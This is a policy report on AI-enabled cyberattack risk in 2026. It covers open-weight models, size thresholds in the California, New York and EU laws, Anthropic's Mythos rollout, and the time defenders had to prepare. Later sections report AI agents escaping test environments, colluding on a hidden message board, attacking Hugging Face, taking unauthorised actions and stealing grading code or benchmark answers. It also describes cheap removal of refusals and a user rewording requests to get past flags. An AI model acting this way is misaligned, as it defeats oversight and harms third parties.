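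The largest developers have also failed to control their systems. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments and broke into other companies. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. These incidents were accidents, not misuse, but they are a reason not to assume that developers with large budgets control their systems well, or that only newer developers have something to learn.

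### What still works once weights are public

Users who download a model can remove its refusals. They don't need the skill to do this themselves, since the Dutch officials who tested Artex got an unrestricted version of GLM-5.3 through an outside provider. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. Refusals are still worth having because they stop casual users and those who rely on an unaltered hosted copy.

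Classifiers and bans work only where a supplier runs the model. Licence terms reach somewhat further, since an identifiable hosting company has a reason to obey them, but an attacker has none. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's licence, which prohibited military use but allegedly failed to prevent it in China.

Filtering is more durable because it keeps some knowledge out of the model. To restore it, an attacker has to find suitable data, pay for further training and check that it worked. This is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a much smaller one for a state or a skilled criminal group. Filtering should also work better for specialised dangerous knowledge, as in parts of biology, than for hacking, where general programming skill can make up for much of what is missing. An agent with internet access may be able to look up some of what the developer removed.

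Testing before release is still useful because it can change the decision to release. AISI warned, as quoted by The Decoder, that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that finds a dangerous ability before publishing the weights can filter the training data and retrain, or offer the model only through its own service. Finding it after publication can still help defenders prepare, but the developer cannot recall the weights.

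Moonshot's two-stage release already provides a natural point for such a decision, but the interval between the stages is short. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days after the model's launch on 23 October. AISI published its results on 8 December. If Moonshot had waited for them, it would have known before releasing the weights that its model could match Mythos 5 on simulated networks and refused nothing. A delay of about five weeks would have lost it some customers who want to run the model themselves, but it could have kept selling access through its own service.

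## Laws that apply only above a size threshold

Governments can require safety work that developers don't do voluntarily. But California, New York and the European Union reserve their heaviest duties for developers or models above a certain size. Newer developers can fall below the threshold even when their models are nearly as capable as those of established developers.

### Three laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two thresholds. A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a company that trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

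Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, but they must also report serious safety incidents and may not punish safety staff who raise concerns. A company that has never trained a model above the compute threshold has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

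New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two thresholds and similar duties, but gives developers less time to report incidents. Large developers must also register, disclose their main owners and share the cost of the office that oversees them. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later.

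The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. The Act has no revenue threshold and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model that used less, because of its capabilities or its reach. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties, and developers that don't sign it must show that they comply in another way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU requires disclosures to regulators, while California requires public ones.

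| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Duties below it | Basic public report and incident reports within 15 days, but only for developers above the compute threshold | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
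| Open weights | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Modified models | A developer's later training counts towards the total | Same as California | A firm that modifies another's model takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute |
| Foreign developers | No special provision | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Covered if they offer the model in the EU, usually through a representative there |
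| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

The state laws are weaker on smaller developers than the table suggests, because the fines apply only to large ones. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* notes, for example, that New York bans frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no means of enforcing the ban against smaller ones. It also mentions a federal executive order of December 2025 that threatens both laws by raising the possibility of lawsuits against states with "onerous" AI laws.

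Both states define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For biological and other weapons, the model need only have given expert-level help. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which people chose the targets and supervised the agents, as Artex users do, might therefore fall outside the definition however much damage it did. This is a serious omission in a law about misuse, because a person who directs an attack is at least as dangerous as an unsupervised agent.

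The definition deals better with marginal risk. Developers can disregard information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. So the baseline doesn't rise with every release, as it can when developers compare a new model with its rivals.

Neither state law has special rules for open weights. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so it requires the same report as selling access to a closed model. But the duty to secure weights covers only unreleased ones, and a developer has no duty to limit what people do with downloaded copies.

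### The reasons for thresholds

Legislators had good reasons to base the thresholds on computing power. The strongest models once needed the most computing power, so the largest training runs were the most likely to produce a new danger, as Pilz and colleagues argued. A developer also knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, but can't be sure what the model will be able to do until training is finished. SB 53 directs officials who review its definitions to prefer thresholds that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

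Revenue thresholds exist because the same duty, such as paying for a safety team, is harder for a small firm to meet. SB 53's findings state that the law aims not to burden smaller companies "behind the frontier".

In those findings, the legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but its task is to keep them focused on the most advanced models and on well-resourced developers. Even if it did this perfectly, the definitions could still leave out a model that can do everything the leading models could do six months earlier.

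### Z.ai and the revenue threshold

Z.ai's revenue of about $105 million in 2025 was 21% of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the company was exempt from the law's heaviest duties in 2026 however much computing it used. It has the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer if it has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and otherwise has no duties under SB 53. Yet by August 2026 Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

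The heavier duties also apply late, because the threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. If Z.ai's revenue passed $500 million early in 2026, the duties would not begin until January 2027. That delay is longer than the four to eight months open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

Revenue is a poor measure of what Z.ai can afford. The company was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, so selling new shares worth 0.1% of that would raise $65 million, enough to pay for a lot of testing. Legislators could add a threshold based on market value, but share prices fluctuate and many AI companies are private.

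Spending on training is more closely related to what a developer can build. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. That lower threshold could have covered developers that copy the incumbents' models cheaply, although the state would have had to prove the copying. The amended Act contains neither figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough.

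A spending threshold also has weaknesses. Outsiders rarely know what a training run cost, and as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. But it would not exempt a company merely because it gives its models away or sells them at a loss.

### Claude and the compute threshold

The compute threshold has become less reliable even for established developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.

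California's SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained, or started training, at least one model above the size threshold. It also covers every model above the threshold, including any that Anthropic uses only internally. But developers must publish risk assessments only for models above the threshold, so a Claude model below it could be among the best in the world and not need one. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving these smaller models. Anthropic publishes assessments anyway, but a competitor could lawfully stop publishing them.

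Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. If well-informed outsiders get these figures wrong, regulators would also have trouble telling which models exceed the threshold without the developer's records.

The EU's lower threshold catches more models, but it may miss some capable open-weight ones. A common approximation for a model's main training run is

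operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small fraction of the total. If a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the run takes 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU's threshold and about a fourteenth of California's. If the developer then uses as much computing again on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which triggers the EU's presumption but is still below California's threshold.

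Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability every year, so more dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. If the computing needed for some dangerous capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, below California's threshold, and 7.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, below the EU's. Legislators could lower the thresholds at the same rate. The rules would then apply to more companies each year, which is the right result if all of those companies can build something dangerous.

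Compute is an even worse guide to the risk from modifying a model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a congressional finding that cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. At $3 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, that sum buys about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A firm that modifies a model at the EU's threshold takes on duties only if it uses about 1,600 times that much compute. A compute threshold makes sense for changes that add capability, but removing safeguards takes very little compute.

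### Thresholds based on tests

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability, regardless of who trained it or how much the training cost. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, has recommended that the government define which models need testing before their developers publish the weights, and release the test results where possible. The Commission can already do something similar by designating models, but designation does little good after the weights are published.

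A law based on a model's dangerous capabilities would have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability AISI measured directly. It would also exempt large models with no dangerous skills, which a compute threshold covers unnecessarily.

The main objection is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. Fully testing every model would heavily burden startups and university researchers, so a regulator could begin with a cheap screening test. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, a screening test costs $5,000 and a full test costs $500,000. Fully testing every model would cost $50 million, while screening them all and fully testing the ten with the highest scores would cost $5.5 million.

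Screening can miss dangerous models, though. A quick test may not reveal a model's full capabilities, and a developer could train its model to do badly on it. Developers might also spend millions on a model and then learn that they could not publish it as planned. A size threshold is easier to plan around. A law can combine the two methods, using size to determine who must prepare a safety framework in advance and test results to determine which models need stronger safeguards.

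### Duties on hosts and customers

Rules for hosting companies would apply to a model regardless of its developer's size or nationality. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that someone must be responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models, and notes that cloud companies and app stores already screen software to varying degrees. It concedes that liability would not deter every harmful release and that no inspection can guarantee a model has no hidden flaws.

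The duties would have to depend on what each company does, since a website that only distributes weights can do little more than decide which models to list. Popular sites could make a dangerous model harder to find, but copies would spread elsewhere, as copies of Artex did. Strict liability might also lead sites to remove harmless models from unknown researchers, since checking them would cost more than they bring in.

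Laws could also require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. Checks on people who rent enough chips to train a large model would affect few customers, but they would miss attackers, who only need to run a model that has already been trained. K3.1 Pro cost $42 per successful run in AISI's simulation, so an attacker could pay for about 240 such runs a month without reaching a reporting threshold of $10,000. A much lower threshold would catch more attackers, but cloud companies would have to collect identity documents from students, hobbyists and small businesses.

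Neither measure covers an attacker who runs a model at home or uses a host in a country without such rules. Both are still worth considering because the best open-weight models need expensive hardware, which many attackers will rent. Requiring hosts to keep records and respond to warnings would be cheaper than requiring them to check every customer, and would help investigators after an attack.

### Tracking Chinese models

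The House committees' November 2026 report instead singles out models by country of origin. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic tests of Chinese models. The committees would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that the federal ban would allow narrow exceptions.

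The investigation's cases show why the committees want better records. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved 25 families of Chinese models for substantial uses, each costing at least $5,000 to run. With a list of models, a company could quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

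But tracking protects a model's users and does almost nothing for people whom someone else attacks with it. A ban for federal contractors has the same limit. American open-weight models would not solve the problem of misuse either, because an attacker can download them as easily as Chinese ones. The committees still recommend a national effort to build American models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote their use.

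A ban would also have drawbacks. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could replace most others almost immediately. Defenders could also lose a useful tool. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, commercial services refused to analyse the evidence because it contained malicious code. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that Hugging Face's security team used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. If power companies were banned from using Chinese models, their security staff could face the same refusals and have no alternative, unless they had an American open-weight model or vetted access to a closed one.

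### Whether strict rules favour incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often raise the reasonable concern that it protects incumbents from competition. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law that required everyone to do so would cost them little and smaller rivals much more. Incumbents would also gain customers from a ban on cheap Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee relies partly on an American developer's tests of Z.ai's model to argue that such models are dangerous, though it also cites the government's own assessment.

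The existing state laws fit this argument poorly, because they exempt small companies and impose costs on large ones. The technology industry also lobbied against the RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul then proposed to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). The lobbying doesn't show what incumbents wanted, because the industry also includes investors and startups. But replacing a $100 million spending threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold mainly helps well-funded newcomers that spend heavily and have little revenue, and it doesn't help a company with billions in sales.

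A law with a size threshold can still favour the largest firms it covers. If New York divided a $10 million annual cost equally among ten developers, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. Fees in proportion to revenue would avoid this problem.

Duties based on capability would cover more small developers, which would increase the danger of protecting incumbents. Governments could reduce that danger by paying for the tests, as Britain and the United States already do for some open-weight models. They could also exempt academic research, as New York does for its universities, as long as the exemption ends when a university publishes a model with dangerous abilities. Delay would be harder to compensate for, because a two-month wait for test results could use up much of a startup's money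 while an incumbent kept selling its other models. Regulators could limit that harm by setting a firm deadline for their own tests and letting the startup sell monitored access to its model until testing ends.

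## Mythos and the risks that stay with the largest developers

A developer can restrict a dangerous model without a law requiring it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. This gave defenders some time to prepare. Events since April roughly show how long that time lasted and how well defenders used it.

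### Who got access

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users of Mythos were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not release the model to the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

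On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. Anthropic's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. But many partners supply software to others, so their repairs also protect customers who never used the model.

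Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how access then changed. In June, a small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5, the next version. The US government then issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. It later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. In October, Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme to which any qualifying security team can apply. Mythos 5.2, released in November, is available to vetted security teams and life scientists for $8 per million input tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

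No government could impose such a suspension on an open-weight model. But the order took the newest model away from defenders as well as from anyone who might have misused it.

### What defenders found and fixed

The partners soon found far more flaws than they could repair. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

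Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table shows progress as of 22 May.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

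If the same share of the unchecked flaws is serious, these projects contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By 45 days after the launch, maintainers had patched 75 of them. At that pace, they would have patched about 350, or 9%, by early November. They probably did better, because Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure period. But some maintainers had already asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

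The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities on the same date. Together with Anthropic's figures, this implies that maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws and about 2% of the others, so they were at least prioritizing the serious ones. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

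The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures that outsiders cannot check. He is right that they cannot check the totals, though Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. Mozilla's comparison is evidence of a large improvement over Anthropic's previous model, but it did not include competitors' models. There is better evidence that Mythos Preview led in building exploits. It came first on two academic benchmarks, although Anthropic had supported their development.

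### How long the preparation time lasted

Preparation time for Mythos Preview began on 7 April, or a few weeks earlier for partners who had already been testing it. When it ended depends on how closely an open-weight model had to match Mythos Preview.

| Open-weight model | Weights available | Time since 7 April | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 2 to 3 months | Similar to Anthropic's earlier Opus models |
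| Kimi K3 | Late July | Nearly 4 months | Completed one simulated attack, but less often, and was much weaker at exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 4 to 5 months | Could build complete exploits unaided |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November | About 7 months | Matched the newer Mythos 5 on simulated networks |

Defenders therefore had four to seven months, depending on the skill. The organisations that joined in June had two months less. Most organisations had no access to the model for much of this time and depended on other people's patches.

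On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). Z.ai and Moonshot came close sooner than that. The prediction may still prove accurate, since two companies are not "many", but a defender who had planned on at least six months would have been unprepared.

### Adapting to a capability that will spread

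In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it permanently. She was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees with them that AI could make it much easier to carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions of people, but disagrees about the remedy.

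Her argument distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from those that target a fixed level of capability. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it and a government can keep track of them, but any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. The risk of misuse depends on fixed levels of capability, because a model that can help a novice attack a power grid is no less dangerous once better models exist.

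Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on any given AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and ongoing investment, and were partly enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

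Toner concludes that governments and companies should treat the months before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". They could use the time to help operators of essential services improve their security, build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery after an attack. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports short delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts of dangerous capabilities also lengthen it by letting the work start earlier.

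Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Nobody can prepare for such a technique by watching only closed models. Artex is a partial example, because it made cheap existing models more useful to attackers.

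### Whether restriction is pointless

Tom Uren (2026) says in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Uren's main example is a man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man often gave vague instructions and let the models work out the details. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations between them, and he got past these by rewording his requests and insisting he had permission. Uren believes that by June 2026 an open-weight model running on the man's own computer could have done the same work.

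This is good evidence that routine hacking does not require the best models, but much weaker evidence that restricting Mythos was pointless. When Uren wrote, no open-weight model that AISI had tested came close to Mythos Preview, so the restriction still denied attackers some hacking ability. Anthropic could not withhold that ability on its own, though, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump.

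Uren and Toner both want better defences, but they disagree about how much a delay of a few months helps. That depends on how fast defenders fix weaknesses. If they fix 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month, 48% are left after seven months, and the delay has done a lot of good. If they fix only 2% a month, 87% are left, and attackers find almost as many openings as they would have without the delay.

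In 2026, defenders used the time well to find flaws and, in large companies, to write patches. Palo Alto Networks issued more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne of the British NCSC says the Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. But patches protect only those who install them, and the attackers who used cheap models that autumn mostly got in through familiar weaknesses. This suggests many organisations had not used the time to fix even the problems they could have known about.

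### Why attackers may gain more for now

Martin reports an explanation for this from Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC. Chismon argues that an exploit either works or does not, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal of success. Defensive work often has no clear end point. It also happens on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack. Somebody therefore has to weigh each change and answer for it, while an attacker who fails can try again.

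Chismon's argument fits the results of Project Glasswing. Finding a flaw in source code resembles an attacker's task, because a researcher can check whether the flaw is real, and the model did it very quickly. Judging the flaws, repairing them and installing the fixes involved people, and that work piled up. If he is right, giving defenders a better model first will help less than the difference in capability suggests, unless they also get more staff and permission to act faster. He recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising intelligence about threats.

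The NCSC expects the danger to increase until at least 2028. In November, Horne spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports a warning of AI-powered ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028. Horne had earlier forecast that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

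Horne also said that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. If so, states will remain the main threat to essential services for some time. But criminals commonly use ransomware, and a gang that locks a hospital's or water company's computers for money can endanger lives without intending a catastrophe.

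### New capabilities still appear at the largest developers

While open-weight models were catching up with Mythos, the largest developers moved ahead again. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones.

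*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the network, and that AISI's head said he had expected it to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

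The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and KBY Technologies reports that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic standards.

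Many criminals could afford $168, but OpenAI's control over GPT-6.2 Astra keeps them from using it this way. Ordinary customers face safeguards that AISI had switched off. Until an open-weight model can do the same, the risk from this capability depends almost entirely on OpenAI's filters, account checks and security.

The NCSC expects that to change during 2027. It says open-weight models lag the leading models by four to six months, so one could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, between mid-March and mid-May. The agency advises organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to patch the rest within hours. That is demanding when maintainers of open-source software take an average of two weeks just to write a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found.

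### Unreleased models, theft and insiders

The largest developers also have models that nobody outside the companies can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

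Keeping a model secret prevents customers from misusing it, but can also leave defenders less time to prepare. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in a year, defenders lose every month of that year in which they don't know about the capability. Limited release to defenders, as with Mythos Preview, avoids much of this problem.

A thief could end the preparation time in a day by publishing the stolen weights. The chance of a successful theft is unknown, but if it were 1% a month, it would be about 7% over seven months and 11% over a year. A state that stole a model might keep it secret, and small attackers would then gain nothing, but a criminal could sell it or post it online.

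Two cases from October 2026 show that people get inside these companies. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic called the intrusion limited and said it did not expose weights or source code.

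Both cases show that the risk at established developers depends on employees and suppliers as well as on filters. They don't show that an outsider could steal a model, since developers should protect weights much more strictly than salary records. A newer developer that publishes its weights has nothing comparable to lose after release, so the risk from employees and suppliers is largest at the firms with the strongest closed models.

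### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. This was an accident, not misuse, because nobody intended the harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI has said that five agents also ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code.

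The case shows that a rich developer can lose control of its agents. It is also some evidence about security against people, because a thief or a dishonest employee would try to get past some of the same internal barriers. But retrieving grading code is a much smaller breach than copying a model's weights.

The break-in is weak evidence of how well OpenAI catches customers who want to cause harm, since that work relies on account records and classifiers. It also does not show that smaller developers have better control. A firm with fewer tests and investigators might have a similar accident and never discover it. OpenAI could at least be held to account afterwards. California sued it in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

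Other organisations have had similar accidents. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* describes 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during AISI's own tests, some of them against real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no real-world harm.

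The instructions may have been part of the cause, because AISI had told the models to imagine that they were experts in a hacking contest. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Schneier read the prompts AISI published and concluded that the models had gone beyond their assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. Clearer instructions might prevent some accidents, but they would not stop a person who wants an agent to attack. In a UKTN article (2026), the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, calls for real-time oversight because detecting an incident afterwards is not enough, and this applies equally to misuse.

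### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In May, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. It later released its Fable models with filters that block or limit dangerous work. The pause suggests the company does not consider those filters strong enough for its next models.

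While it lasts, the pause keeps the newest capabilities from customers who might get past a filter or use a stolen account. It does not affect the models Anthropic already sells, and it does not bind OpenAI, Google or any developer of open-weight models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, attackers can use that one, and the pause will no longer protect the public.

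The pause gives defenders more time to prepare only if some of them can use the new models during it. Anthropic's programme for vetted security teams could provide that access. Without it, a long pause would leave defenders with the current models while newer developers catch up.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The release pause has no fixed end date, and its length will depend on how quickly the filters improve and whether Anthropic is willing to keep losing sales to competitors that do not pause.
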